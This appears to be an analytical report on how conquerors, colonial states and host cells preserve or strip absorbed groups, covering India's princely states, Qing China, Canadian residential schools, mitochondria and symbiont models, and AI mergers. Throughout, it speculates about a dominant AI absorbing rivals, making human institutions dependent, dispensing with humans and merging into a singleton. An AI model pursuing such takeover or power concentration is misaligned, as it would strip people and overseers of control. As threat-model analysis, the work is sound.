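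The East India Company, the trading firm through which Britain first ruled India, was at first too weak to govern everything it could influence. After victories in 1817 and 1818 it became the dominant power and imposed similar terms on all the remaining kings. A king kept his throne, courts and taxes, but he could not declare war, deal with other states or employ Europeans without British permission. Many treaties limited the size of his army, and some kings paid more than a quarter of their revenue in tribute. Britain mostly left their laws alone, though it asked the ruler of Panna to abolish *sati*, the burning of widows. Some states later adopted British India's legal codes and currency, usually without compulsion.

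Lord Dalhousie, governor-general from 1848 to 1856, wanted the territory itself. Indian kings without sons commonly adopted an heir, and earlier governors had usually accepted this. Between 1836 and 1847 fifteen rulers died without a natural heir, and the Company annexed only one of their states. Under what became known as the Doctrine of Lapse, Dalhousie refused to recognise adopted heirs and annexed Satara, Sambalpur, Jhansi and Nagpur. He also annexed Oudh, accusing its king of misrule.

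In 1857 Indian soldiers in the Company's army mutinied, and the revolt spread across much of northern India. Historians disagree about its causes, but some of its leaders came from states the Company had annexed. The Rani of Jhansi, whose adopted son Dalhousie had refused to recognise as heir, died fighting the British in 1858. Many other rulers sent Britain troops or sheltered Europeans. The British Crown then took over the Company's territories, and Queen Victoria announced that "we desire no extension of our present territorial possessions". Officials sent the rulers written guarantees that Britain would accept their adopted heirs.

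After that, Britain left the thrones in place but kept the right to remove a king who governed badly. It deposed rulers in 21 of the 71 states that Iyer studied, generally replacing them with relatives.

When Britain left in 1947, the princes signed treaties of accession to India or Pakistan, some of them under threat of force. Hyderabad's ruler held out until the Indian army invaded in 1948. By 1950 India had brought all the states within its borders under its ordinary laws and administration. The princes kept their titles and received pensions, known as privy purses, which the new constitution guaranteed. In 1971 Parliament amended the constitution to abolish both. This was another case of Fearon's commitment problem, because the princes had handed over their land and soldiers in return for a promise they could no longer enforce.

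Several former princes went into politics and won elections. Their families' standing with voters turned out to be harder to abolish than their titles.

### What difference the princes made

If the princes had kept power in name only, their subjects' lives should have resembled those of people under direct British rule. Iyer tested this by comparing schools, clinics and roads in formerly princely and formerly British districts decades after independence.

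Simply comparing the districts Britain annexed with the former princely states would mislead, because Britain had taken the better farmland. The annexed districts get about 1,500 millimetres of rain a year, compared with 1,080 in the former princely states, and have larger harvests. Iyer needed annexations unrelated to land quality, and found some under the Doctrine of Lapse. A king's death without a son between 1848 and 1856 made annexation much more likely, but should have no direct effect on village schools in 1981.

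Eight states lost a ruler this way. Dalhousie wanted to annex all eight and succeeded in four, which contain 16 of the 20 districts involved. He failed in the other four for reasons outside his control; in Karauli, for instance, the Company's directors overruled him. Iyer therefore compared all the districts where such a death occurred, whether or not they were annexed, with the other districts that were still under Indian rulers when Dalhousie arrived.

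For example, after allowing for geography, the share of villages with a road was 13.4 percentage points lower where a ruler had died without an heir. But such a death raised the probability of annexation by only about 67 points, because some states escaped annexation and Britain annexed a few others for different reasons. Dividing 13.4 by 0.67 gives an estimated reduction of about 20 points under direct rule, which is very large when only 43 per cent of villages had a road. Middle schools and health centres were also scarcer under direct rule, infant mortality and poverty were higher, and the apparent farming advantage of British-ruled areas disappeared.

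To test whether a king's death without an heir did lasting damage by itself, Iyer looked at similar deaths between 1858 and 1884, when Britain no longer annexed states. She found no significant effect on public services overall. A more serious weakness is that her main result depends heavily on four annexed states. When she used a method suited to small samples, the overall difference was only just significant at the 5 per cent level.

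The princes spent more on such things partly because they stayed in power longer. A typical state had four or five kings between 1858 and 1947, while British India had 24 governors-general, and in 1936 two-thirds of its district officers had been in their posts for less than a year. Travancore announced free primary education in 1817, and Baroda made it compulsory in 1892. The princes also taxed their subjects more heavily, but Iyer found that this did not explain the gap.

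The threat of removal probably mattered too. States whose king Britain had deposed ended up with no more public services than British districts. Landlords who collected taxes for Britain in British-ruled territory could lose their position only by failing to pay, and the districts they dominated did worse than other British districts. Indirect rule seems to have served ordinary people best when the local ruler had real power and could lose it for governing badly, which required an overlord who cared at least a little about how the ruler governed.

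The effects have since faded. Iyer and Weir (2024), in *The Colonial Legacy in India*, repeated the comparison using later censuses. The estimated gap in middle schools was still 8 percentage points in 2001, though too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and by 2011 it was below 1 point. They credit Indian governments for deliberately building schools, clinics and roads in places that lacked them.

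### When the conquered changed the conqueror

Sometimes the conquerors borrowed from the people they conquered. Rome subdued the Greek world in the second century BC and sacked Corinth the same year it burned Carthage. The poet Horace later wrote that captive Greece had taken her savage conqueror captive.

In the third century BC, Rome had soldiers, laws and engineers but almost no written literature. Livius Andronicus, a Greek who had probably come to Rome as a prisoner, translated the *Odyssey* into Latin. Romans also had no philosophical schools and little formal training in rhetoric, although ambitious men needed rhetoric in the courts and assemblies. Greek slaves and hostages became their teachers. The historian Polybius, one of a thousand leading Greeks whom Rome deported to Italy in 167 BC, became a close friend of Scipio Aemilianus, the general who later destroyed Carthage. Some senators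 hated this Greek influence, and in 161 BC the Senate had philosophers and teachers of rhetoric expelled from the city, with little lasting effect.

Greek cities generally kept their councils and festivals, but Rome decided whether they went to war. They also kept their language. Rome governed its eastern provinces largely in Greek, and the eastern half of the empire still used it more than a thousand years after Corinth fell to Rome.

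Much of China's system of government survived the Mongol conquest, but Chinese scholars lost control of it. Khubilai Khan, a grandson of Genghis Khan, proclaimed the Yuan dynasty in 1271 and completed the conquest of southern China in 1279. The Mongols had no system of their own for taxing and judging tens of millions of farmers, so Khubilai governed through ministries on the Chinese model. But he gave many of the senior posts to Mongols and Central Asians. The examinations once used to select China's officials did not resume until 1315, and then with quotas that favoured non-Chinese candidates. The court was still Mongol in language and loyalties when the dynasty fell in 1368 and it retreated to the steppe.

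The Manchus, who founded the Qing dynasty and took Beijing in 1644, borrowed more. The Chinese outnumbered them by perhaps a hundred to one, and the Manchus needed the scholars' cooperation as well as their skills. They had copied the six ministries of the preceding Ming dynasty more than a decade before they took its capital. Within a few years of arriving, they had restored the examinations and issued a legal code taken largely from the Ming one. They put a Manchu and a Chinese official jointly in charge of each ministry.

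The Qing rulers were much less tolerant about hair. In 1645 they ordered Chinese men, on pain of death, to shave the front of their heads and wear the rest of their hair in a Manchu braid. The hairstyle had no administrative value, but it showed who had submitted. The order provoked revolts, and Qing troops massacred people in several cities that resisted.

By the nineteenth century most Manchus in China spoke Chinese in daily life. Historians still disagree about whether the Manchus' Qing dynasty succeeded by adopting Chinese ways, as Ping-ti Ho held, or by staying distinct and governing Mongols and Tibetans through separate institutions, as Evelyn Rawski argued in reply. Both may be right about different parts of the empire. Either way, the Manchus borrowed China's methods of government but kept command of the army and the throne.

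### Keeping the people and suppressing the culture

Canada's policy was close to the opposite of indirect rule. From the 1880s its government funded a national system of residential schools for indigenous children, and churches ran most of the schools. About 150,000 children attended before the last schools closed in the 1990s. Staff often punished them for speaking their own languages and taught them that their parents' religions were false. From 1885 to 1951 Canada also banned the potlatch, a ceremonial feast at which peoples of the Pacific coast confirmed titles and gave away wealth.

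Duncan Campbell Scott, the official in charge, told a parliamentary committee in 1920 that he wanted to continue until every Indian had been "absorbed into the body politic". Patrick Wolfe would have called this elimination. This report calls it a form of absorption, because the policy kept a people's members while trying to end their organisation and replace their aims. But it did not reliably keep those members alive. Canada's Truth and Reconciliation Commission identified about 3,200 deaths among the pupils in its 2015 report and believed the true number was higher.

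Britain needed India's kings because it had few officials and almost no settlers there. Canada had its own officials and many settlers who wanted land. Its treaty obligations to indigenous peoples would also shrink if fewer of them counted as Indian. Indigenous governments were therefore of no use to the Canadian state and something of a burden.

The policy succeeded only in part. Families kept holding potlatches in secret, and the ceremony returned openly after 1951. The languages suffered more, and in the 2021 census about 13 per cent of indigenous people in Canada said they could hold a conversation in an indigenous language. A ceremony can recover from a long interruption if some people remember it, but a language is in serious danger once parents stop speaking it to their children.

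### Why preserved institutions lasted

A ruler may keep a conquered people's institutions because they are useful, because they are hard to remove, or because the ruler values them for their own sake. The reason affects how long they will last. Institutions kept because they are useful are in danger once the ruler has a substitute, and those kept because they are hard to remove are in danger once their defenders weaken. Only institutions the ruler values for their own sake should survive both changes.

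The best evidence on usefulness comes from armed groups in the eastern Congo. *On the Origins of Direct Rule* (Henn, Marchais and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs 249 periods in which such a group controlled one of 106 villages. The groups often left the village chief to organise taxes or judge disputes, and they delegated more to chiefs whom villagers regarded as powerful. Over the years, the groups took over justice and added their own taxes on roads, mills and markets, while the chiefs went on collecting theirs. Some chiefs had helped to make themselves less necessary by campaigning early on for villagers to accept the group. These groups were small and insecure, and held a village for about four years on average, so the pattern may not apply to an empire. However, it resembles what happened to the Uighurs once the Mongols had found other administrators.

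Usefulness alone cannot explain why Britain kept the princely states, because it already had a substitute. Until 1857 it was annexing states and running them with its own officials, and it stopped after a revolt in which it nearly lost northern India. The expense of removing the princes better explains why their states lasted another ninety years. British officials did watch expenses. In 1920 the governor of the North West Frontier Province, discussing payments to a tribal militia, said he was "averse to giving a penny more than is absolutely necessary".

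However, a shortage of men and money does not fully explain why Britain relied on Indian elites. *The Comparative Politics of Colonialism and Its Legacies* (De Juan and Pierskalla, 2017) reports a study by Lee, which found that Britain was much less likely to rule through existing elites when wars in Europe were using up its resources than in peacetime. If shortages were the whole explanation, Britain should have relied on those elites most during the wars.

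The influence of a ruler's values is harder to isolate. Some British officials sincerely admired Indian tradition, and French republicans disliked monarchy. But Naseemullah and Staniland point out that a general philosophy of empire cannot explain why the same government ruled neighbouring districts differently. Greek learning is the clearest case of something a conqueror kept partly for its own sake. Rome did not need it to collect taxes, and wealthy Romans kept paying for Greek tutors long after Latin had its own literature.

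Independent India had no such attachment to its princes. It had its own civil service, it no longer faced any princely armies, and many of its politicians thought hereditary privilege had no place in a republic. The princes lost their power within three years and their titles within twenty-four. A dominant AI might also have little need for human institutions and little reason to fear them. Their survival would then depend on whether it valued them.

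## What does a cell keep after another cell takes it in?

Mitochondria descend from a bacterium that began living inside another cell at least 1.8 billion years ago. Biologists call the outer cell in such a relationship the host and the inner one the symbiont.

Mitochondria are the best available evidence of where permanent absorption can lead. The bacterium they descend from did very well by some measures, since a single human cell can hold thousands of copies of mitochondrial DNA. But mitochondria can no longer live outside a cell, and their DNA contains the instructions for only a small fraction of their parts.

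### From bacterium to mitochondrion

Nobody knows how the bacterium got in. The host may have swallowed it as food and failed to digest it, or the bacterium may have invaded as a parasite. Or the two cells may have first lived side by side, each using the other's waste, and gradually merged. Zachar and Boza (2020), in *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes*, think one cell was exploiting the other from the start, because biologists have found no clear case of an endosymbiosis that grew out of mutual feeding. They admit that there is no direct evidence for any of these accounts. They are more confident that the present relationship cannot reveal the original one, since so much evolution separates the two. Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues (2019), in *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses*, reviewed natural and laboratory-evolved partnerships and also think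 that the host often gains first at its partner's expense, and that any mutual benefit evolves later.

To persist inside a host that fed on bacteria, the captured bacteria had to reproduce at least as fast as the host digested them. Some of them also had to end up in each daughter cell when the host divided.

Once inside, the bacteria began to lose genes. The host already made some of the molecules they needed, so mutations that broke the bacteria's own genes for making those molecules did no harm. The bacteria also had little chance to exchange DNA with other bacteria. A population that cannot mix its genes tends to accumulate harmful mutations, because it cannot combine the undamaged parts of different genomes.

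Other genes moved. When a mitochondrion breaks open, pieces of its DNA can end up in the host's nucleus, the compartment that holds most of a cell's genes. At first such a copy usually does nothing. It becomes useful if it lands near a stretch of DNA that switches it on and, in most cases, if it also picks up a sequence that works as an address label. The host's machinery then makes the protein in the main body of the cell, and channels in the mitochondrion's membranes recognise the label and pull the protein in. After that, a mutation can delete the mitochondrion's own copy of the gene without killing the cell. Many biologists treat this combination of gene transfer and protein import as what distinguishes an organelle, a working part of a cell, from a symbiont that merely lives there, as Gruber (2019) explains in *What's in a name?*

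Mitochondria and chloroplasts retain few genes. Chloroplasts, which carry out photosynthesis in plants and algae, also descend from a captured bacterium. Kelly (2021), in *The economics of organellar gene loss and endosymbiotic gene transfer*, puts the genes that remain in both at fewer than 5 per cent of those in their free-living relatives. For mitochondria alone, Butenko, Lukeš and colleagues (2024), in *Mitochondrial genomes revisited*, put the loss at more than 99 per cent. Human mitochondrial DNA encodes 13 proteins, and genes in the nucleus supply about a thousand others, according to Karakaidos and Rampias (2020), in *Mitonuclear Interactions in the Maintenance of Mitochondrial Integrity*.

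Most of the loss happened early. The original bacterium probably had thousands of protein genes. By the time of the last common ancestor of animals, plants, fungi and their single-celled relatives, perhaps 70 remained in the mitochondrion. The jakobids, a group of single-celled organisms, still have almost that many in their mitochondria, while some parasites have only one or two.

A takeover can preserve some of a group's members, skills, organisation and aims without preserving the others. In this case, the members and skills survived best. The bacterium's descendants, mitochondria, are everywhere, and they still use oxygen to release energy from food. Their organisation now depends on parts that the host makes. Bacteria have no aims, but we can compare what their reproduction depends on. A free-living bacterium's line continues if it divides successfully, whereas a mitochondrion's line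 continues only if the whole cell's does.

### Why any genes stay

If the host can make a thousand mitochondrial proteins, it is puzzling that it does not make the last 13. Kelly's explanation starts with the cost of DNA. A yeast cell has one or two copies of each gene in its nucleus but about 200 copies of its mitochondrial genome, and a human cell has about 5,000. Moving a gene to the nucleus saves almost all those copies, but the cell then has to spend energy importing the protein. The net saving is:

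energy saved = cost of the gene's copies in the mitochondria − cost of its copies in the nucleus − cost of importing the protein

The total energy needed to import a protein into the mitochondria is the protein's length times the energy needed per amino acid times the number of copies the mitochondria need.

Suppose a yeast gene is 1,000 base pairs long and each base pair requires about 100 molecules of ATP, which carries energy around the cell. The 200 mitochondrial copies then require 20 million ATP, while two copies in the nucleus require very little by comparison. The gene's protein has about 333 amino acids, and Kelly's main estimate is that importing it uses 2 ATP per amino acid, or about 670 in total. Moving the gene to the nucleus therefore saves energy unless the cell needs more than about 30,000 molecules of that protein. A yeast cell contains roughly 10 million protein molecules,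 about 5 per cent of them in its mitochondria. If there are a thousand kinds of mitochondrial protein, the average is 500 molecules of each, so moving a typical gene saves many times more energy than importing its protein uses.

On this account, the genes that stay should encode proteins the cell needs in huge quantities. Kelly tested this using living bacteria as stand-ins for the ancestors of mitochondria and chloroplasts. Across the known genomes of these organelles, the genes that stayed encode proteins that are more abundant in the bacteria than the proteins whose genes moved or disappeared. But human mitochondria alone show no significant difference.

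Mitochondria may also keep some genes because the proteins they encode are hard to import. Many of the 13 proteins that human mitochondria still make sit in membranes and repel water. Karakaidos and Rampias describe an experiment in which human cells made all 13 outside the mitochondria, each with the same signal meant to direct it into them. Twelve went to a different compartment. Another theory is that mitochondria need certain genes inside them so that they can adjust production quickly when chemical conditions change. Butenko and colleagues find some support for both ideas, but neither explains why some lineages have kept so many more genes than others.

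They also doubt that most transfers were improvements. When researchers moved mitochondrial genes to the nucleus in yeast, even successful transfers left cells with some defect. Butenko and colleagues suggest that genes usually move when a population is small and its mitochondria mutate quickly, because chance can then spread a slightly harmful change. This would explain why genes seem to have moved in bursts, with very long periods of stability between them. Energy savings could still have affected which of these changes lasted.

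Whatever caused the transfers, they are very difficult to reverse. A cell usually survives when a mitochondrion breaks open and spills its DNA, but it dies if it loses its nucleus, so DNA moves mostly from the mitochondria to the nucleus. Kelly argues that genes therefore stay in the nucleus even if keeping them in the mitochondria would later take less energy.

A dominant AI would face a similar choice. It could copy a rival's capability into its own systems, or leave the capability where it was and import the output. Software is very easy to copy, so the AI would probably leave in place only what was hard to move or rebuild, such as a power station or a chip factory.

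### How the host gains control

Mitochondria are too old to show clearly how the host's control began. A better example is *Paulinella*, an amoeba whose ancestor took in a photosynthetic bacterium about 124 million years ago. The bacterium's descendant, the chromatophore, still has a genome of about a million base pairs, at least five times as long as that of a typical chloroplast. Only 40 to 50 of its genes have moved to the amoeba's nucleus.

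Gabr, Stephens and Bhattacharya (2022), in *Loss of key endosymbiont genes may facilitate early host control*, traced the chemical pathways that make the building blocks of DNA. The chromatophore has lost genes for several steps, apparently at random. If it lacks even one essential step, it cannot complete the pathway unless the host supplies the missing protein or its product. Proteins from the amoeba fill some of the gaps. Most of the amoeba's genes for these pathways did not come from the captured bacterium, so the host could use genes it already had.

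The machinery for copying the chromatophore's DNA shows the same pattern. Gabr and colleagues identified 13 of its proteins. Eight are encoded only by the chromatophore's genes, four only by the nucleus, and one by both. The amoeba could therefore limit the chromatophore's growth by supplying less of a few proteins, even though the chromatophore still encodes most of them. Gabr and colleagues inferred this control from gene sequences and did not observe it directly. The arrangement resembles the one in India's princely states, where Britain left a king's courts and taxes alone but could decide who inherited his throne.

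Aphids live on plant sap and tsetse flies on blood, and both depend on bacteria inside special cells for nutrients that their food lacks. *Insect-host control of obligate, intracellular symbiont density* (Whittle, Barreaux and colleagues, 2021) reviews evidence that insects control how many of these bacteria they carry. The tsetse fly's bacteria lack the gene for a protein that normally starts the copying of DNA, and those of one carpenter ant have no known way of starting it. When experimenters gave tsetse flies extra vitamin B1, which the bacteria normally provide, the number of bacteria fell. In weevils, an antimicrobial protein confines the bacteria to their special cells. When researchers silenced the gene for that protein, the bacteria escaped.

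An insect may also get rid of symbionts it no longer needs. Cereal weevils seem to need their symbiotic bacteria to form a hard outer shell. Once the shell has matured, they digest almost all the bacteria outside the ovaries and recover some of the material. Females pass a separate stock in their ovaries to the next generation. Keeping symbionts is a burden on the insect, and in the one study Whittle and colleagues found on the subject, aphids with more bacteria tended to grow and reproduce slightly less well.

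Whittle and colleagues suggest that the host's control may be partly a by-product of genetic decay in the bacteria. Few bacteria pass from a mother to her offspring, so chance plays a large part in which mutations survive, and damaged genes accumulate. Insects that make up for the missing functions do better, which allows the bacteria's genomes to decay further. The host ends up in control even if selection never favoured control for its own sake. A human institution that came to rely on a dominant AI for one essential service after another could lose its independence in much the same way, even if nobody planned to subdue it.

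### Replacement and theft

A host can lose even a symbiont it needs if a substitute becomes available. The cereal weevils' bacteria replaced an older symbiont that many other weevils still have. In some Japanese cicadas, a fungus descended from insect parasites has replaced a bacterium that cicadas had carried for many millions of years. Gruber discusses dinoflagellates, single-celled organisms, that have acquired an entire alga, either in place of their older chloroplast or alongside it. The decay that gives a host control over its symbiont probably also makes replacement more likely, because a symbiont with a badly damaged genome may do its job less well than a newcomer.

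Other organisms take the useful parts and digest the rest. *Elysia chlorotica*, a green sea slug from the Atlantic coast of North America, sucks out the contents of algal cells. It digests most of what it swallows but keeps the chloroplasts in cells lining its gut, where they can go on capturing light for months. Slugs do not inherit chloroplasts, so each has to take its own from algae. Biologists dispute how much the slugs gain from the chloroplasts, because some related species survive long periods in the dark about as well as in the light.

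Stolen chloroplasts eventually fail, partly because the genes for most of the proteins that maintain them were in the alga's nucleus. The single-celled predator *Mesodinium rubrum* delays this by stealing the nucleus as well. It uses the algal genes to maintain and multiply its chloroplasts for several weeks, then has to catch more algae. Another predator, *Dinophysis*, eats *Mesodinium* and takes the stolen chloroplasts for itself.

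These biological examples of stripping show its main weakness, which is that a part may not work for long without the organisation that maintained it. An AI that stripped a human institution could have the same problem if it kept the equipment and records but not the people who knew how to use them.

### Who exploits whom?

Biologists often describe long-lasting endosymbiosis as mutualism, a relationship that benefits both partners. Patrick Keeling and John McCutcheon challenged this view in a 2017 paper subtitled *The feeling is not mutual*. Even when two partners cannot live apart, neither is necessarily better off than its independent ancestors were. The benefits are usually easiest to see for the host, which gains a new source of food or energy. The symbiont gets shelter and nutrients, but its genome decays and it can no longer leave. Keeling and McCutcheon therefore think that exploitation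 is often a better description than mutual benefit. The textbook chapter *Endosymbiosis* (2022) cites them and cautions that, even for mitochondria and chloroplasts, the balance of harm and benefit depends on one's point of reference.

Numbers are a poor measure of whether mitochondria benefited from being taken into another cell. Mitochondria are far more numerous than most free-living bacteria of similar ancestry, but domestic chickens also outnumber every species of wild bird, and few people would conclude that farming has been good for chickens.

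Dependence can also arise without any benefit to the host. In 1966 bacteria infected a laboratory population of amoebas and killed most of them. Within a few years, the survivors' descendants could not live without the bacteria, which now did something for them that uninfected amoebas do for themselves. Sullivan (2017), in *Wolbachia, bottled water, and the dark side of symbiosis*, calls such relationships addictive, because the symbiont creates a need the host did not have before.

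*Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts* (Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study how the relationship between a host and a symbiont evolves, assuming that they already cannot live apart.

Selection acts at two levels. Symbionts that take more for themselves leave more descendants than others in the same host, but hosts with more generous symbionts leave more descendants than other hosts. In the simplest version, the symbiont's behaviour is a number *s*, which is positive if the symbiont provides for the host and negative if it drains the host. The host's reproductive success is e^(*αs*) and the symbiont's is e^(−*βs*), so a higher *s* helps the host and harms the symbiont. The constants *α* and *β* measure how strongly *s* affects the host and the symbiont, respectively.

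Chance complicates this, because in a small population luck can outweigh a slight reproductive advantage. Selection for generous symbionts is therefore more effective when the number of hosts, *N*, is large. Selection for greedy symbionts is more effective when there are many symbionts in each host, a number written *K*. Horizontal transfer, the movement of symbionts between unrelated hosts, also favours greedy ones, because it lets them compete across the whole population. If *m* is the chance that a host takes in one outside symbiont in each generation, symbionts evolve to provide for their hosts only when:

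*αN* > *β*(2*Nm* + *K*)

The table applies this formula to hosts with 1,000 symbionts each. It shows how many hosts there must be before selection favours generous symbionts.

| Chance of taking in an outside symbiont | Selection equally strong on both (*β* = *α*) | Selection ten times stronger on symbionts (*β* = 10*α*) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 per cent | about 1,090 | 50,000 |
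| 10 per cent | 1,250 | No number is enough |
| 100 per cent | No number is enough | No number is enough |

In the full model, hosts also evolve to extract more from their symbionts. If the symbionts are evolving to take more at the same time, the two changes can cancel out. In this stalemate, as Lynch and colleagues call it, each partner takes a great deal from the other, but the host is no better off than it was before they began to adapt to each other.

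In one model, symbionts usually evolve to exploit their hosts, and a host can enslave a symbiont for its own net benefit only under narrow conditions. "Usually" is a judgement about the model, since nobody has counted how often each outcome occurs in nature. A single-celled species can easily meet a threshold of 1,000 hosts. The conditions become narrow when symbionts are more numerous, move between hosts or are under much stronger selection. Rapid mutation in the symbionts raises the threshold further, because it makes selection among hosts less efficient.

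The model also leaves out some possibilities. Its symbionts cannot enslave their host, because all the symbionts competing inside one cell gain equally from anything the host provides. Its hosts cannot evolve ways to keep outside symbionts from entering, though Lynch and colleagues think selection might favour this. They also accept that a symbiosis can begin by opening up a new way of life, as it did for many sap-feeding insects.

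Keeling and McCutcheon agree with Lynch and colleagues that mutual dependence is not evidence of mutual benefit, but they disagree about which side usually loses. Keeling and McCutcheon mostly see hosts exploiting symbionts, whereas in the 2026 model the symbiont more often has the advantage. Some of this disagreement may come from the cases each group considers. Mitochondria and many insect symbionts pass almost entirely from parent to offspring, which is the condition under which the host has the advantage in the model.

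They also use different baselines. A symbiont's loss of freedom matters in a comparison with its free-living ancestors, but Lynch and colleagues start from a relationship that neither side can leave. After that point, a symbiont could gain at its host's expense and still be worse off than if it had never entered the host.

On this model, a dominant AI's control over absorbed AIs might depend partly on who decided which of them were copied. If the absorbed AIs could copy themselves and move between data centres, versions that took more computing power would tend to spread. The dominant AI could prevent this by doing all the copying itself. The tsetse fly has similar control over its symbiont because the symbiont cannot start copying its own DNA.

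### How often absorption lasts

Nearly every bacterium that a larger cell swallows becomes food, though nobody knows the exact fraction. Single-celled predators eat a large share of the bacteria that grow in the sea each day. Digestion lets the predator reuse the bacterium's molecules, but it destroys the bacterium's organisation and stops it from reproducing.

Lasting endosymbiosis has still evolved many times. *Obligate intracellular bacterial pathogens as major players in the metabolic integration* (Bhattacharya, 2025) notes that it is particularly common between bacteria and invertebrates. Organelles are much rarer. All known mitochondria and the chloroplasts of plants and algae each come from a single origin, although some lineages acquired their chloroplasts later by swallowing an alga. *Paulinella* is the only other known case in which a captured photosynthetic bacterium became an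 organelle. In 2024 researchers described what appears to be a fourth origin, a nitrogen-fixing organelle in a marine alga.

*Why is primary endosymbiosis so rare?* uses *Paulinella* as an example and compares the host to a chassis and the photosynthetic bacterium to an engine. It is hard to fit a powerful engine to a cell that did not evolve to control it. Athreya (2025) asks why only some partnerships become a single individual, and tracks how far the partners depend on each other and reproduce in step. Some writers have proposed the same change for humans and AI. Zachar and Boza add that other early partnerships may have formed and died out without leaving a trace.

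These counts do not show how likely a dominant AI would be to absorb its rivals, because a cell eats bacteria for food and cannot assess their other possible uses.

### Evolution cannot plan ahead

The largest difference between a host cell and a dominant AI is that the AI could plan ahead, whereas natural selection, which shaped the cell, has no foresight. Each change in a symbiosis spread by chance or because it helped at the time. An AI could accept a loss now for a later gain, and it could test a substitute before discarding the original. It could also deliberately keep something that was no longer useful.

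Gene loss was also very slow. *Paulinella* has moved only a few dozen genes to its nucleus in 124 million years, and some insects have lived with their symbionts for more than 260 million years. Over so many generations, each partner could adapt as the other changed. An AI might retrain a rival AI in days, or take over a ministry's work in a few years, which would leave the people affected little time to adjust.

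Because evolution is slow, the mitochondrion has also kept some of its genes. Every known species whose mitochondria use oxygen still has a mitochondrial genome, probably because a gene transfer that disrupts the cell's energy supply is very harmful. But a dominant AI that relied on humans for some last essential task could deliberately search for a way to do without them.

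## Could AI systems merge instead of fighting?

When one firm or empire took over another, the loser's people and property often survived, but its aims rarely did. Two AI systems might be able to preserve some of each other's aims by merging. They could build a new AI to pursue those aims, give it everything they control, and shut themselves down.

### Trading and merging

The computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) proposed that AI systems could merge in *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list about AI. Dai started from two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but face higher agency costs, which arise because the people who do the work don't fully share the owners' aims. A larger firm needs more supervisors, who also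 need supervision.

Trading would cost two AIs about as much as it costs two companies, but Dai argued that they could merge at far lower cost. They would design a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. The new AI would pursue the goals they had agreed on, so they would have to check it only while building it. Dai thought checking an AI during construction would be much easier than finding out what program an existing rival was running. He concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton, and he later inferred that such AIs would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves.

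He was less sure about minds that could not build a joint successor but could modify themselves. They could all adopt the same combined utility function, but each would need to verify that the others had done so, perhaps with a trusted third party's help. Once repeated mergers had left only two groups, there would be no third party to check the final merger, so the process might stop with two great powers instead of a singleton.

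Building a joint successor avoids that problem, but the two AIs still have to hand over their chips, factories and weapons. If one does so first, the other can keep its own and attack.

### How a merged AI would divide things

Suppose AI A would win a war against AI B seven times out of ten, and the war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources. On average, fighting would leave A with 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the original total and B with 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. By the logic of Fearon's bargaining model, both would prefer any peaceful split that gave A between 56 and 76 per cent.

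A merged AI needs a rule for choosing one of these splits. Let *x* be A's share, and suppose that each AI's utility is the natural logarithm of its share. This means that extra resources matter a great deal to an AI that has little and much less to one that has plenty. If the weights match the two sides' chances of winning, the merged AI maximises:

0.7 ln *x* + 0.3 ln(1 − *x*)

The total is highest when giving A a little more would add as much as it took away from B. This happens when 0.7/*x* = 0.3/(1 − *x*), so *x* = 0.7. A then gets 70 per cent instead of an average of 56, and B gets 30 per cent instead of 24.

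Now suppose that each AI values resources linearly, so that twice the share is worth exactly twice as much. With the same weights, the merged AI maximises:

0.7*x* + 0.3(1 − *x*) = 0.3 + 0.4*x*

This rises until *x* = 1, so the merged AI would spend everything on A's aims and nothing on B's, and B would do better to fight.

| Arrangement | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| War, on average | 0.56 | 0.24 |
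| Merger, logarithmic utilities, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Merger, linear utilities, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Merger, linear utilities, equal weights | Any split is equally good | Any split is equally good |

Two AIs with linear utilities could still make a deal. They could build the 70–30 split into the new AI as a fixed rule, or hold a lottery that gave A a 70 per cent chance of getting everything. But they could not just have the new AI maximise the sum of their utilities, weighted by their chances of winning.

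An AI with a logarithmic utility function would accept any share, however small, to avoid a war that might leave it with nothing, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A rival less averse to losing could exploit this by insisting on a much better split than its strength alone would justify.

The result also depends on the units of each utility function. Multiplying B's utility function by ten would not change any choice B makes on its own, but in the linear case it would change the sum to 0.7*x* + 3(1 − *x*), and the merged AI would give everything to B. Each side would therefore gain by overstating how strongly it cared. Before merging, they would have to agree on a common scale, such as 0 for each AI's worst possible outcome and 1 for its best.

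Two AIs may have more to gain from merging if their aims are very different, even if the difference makes it harder for them to understand each other. Suppose that A would get 80 per cent of its total possible value from owning space and 20 per cent from owning the Earth, while for B the percentages are reversed. A merged AI that gave their aims equal weight would use space for A's aims and the Earth for B's, and each would get 80 per cent of the value it would get from owning everything. No division of a single uniform prize could give both that much.

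### Why a weighted sum?

The economist John Harsanyi gave the main argument for weighted sums in 1955. He assumed that individuals and the group they belong to all rank uncertain prospects by expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are. He proved that the group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions.

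*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) analyses an agent that acts on behalf of several parties. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy would make one party better off without making another worse off. If the parties have the same beliefs, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some fixed weighted sum of their utilities.

The reason can be seen on a graph where each possible policy is a point, with A's expected utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical. The agent can also choose between policies at random, which fills in the gaps between the points and gives a shape with no dents. At any point on the upper right edge of this shape, a straight line can touch the shape without cutting into it, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

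The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but they need not match anyone's chance of winning a war. In the linear example, the two utilities always add up to 1, so the edge of the shape is a straight line. The 70–30 split maximises the weighted sum only when the weights are equal, and then every other split does too. The merged AI would need a further rule to choose among them.

### When the two sides expect different futures

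Harsanyi's result also requires the parties to have the same beliefs. Critch and Russell show what goes wrong when beliefs differ, using the example of Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

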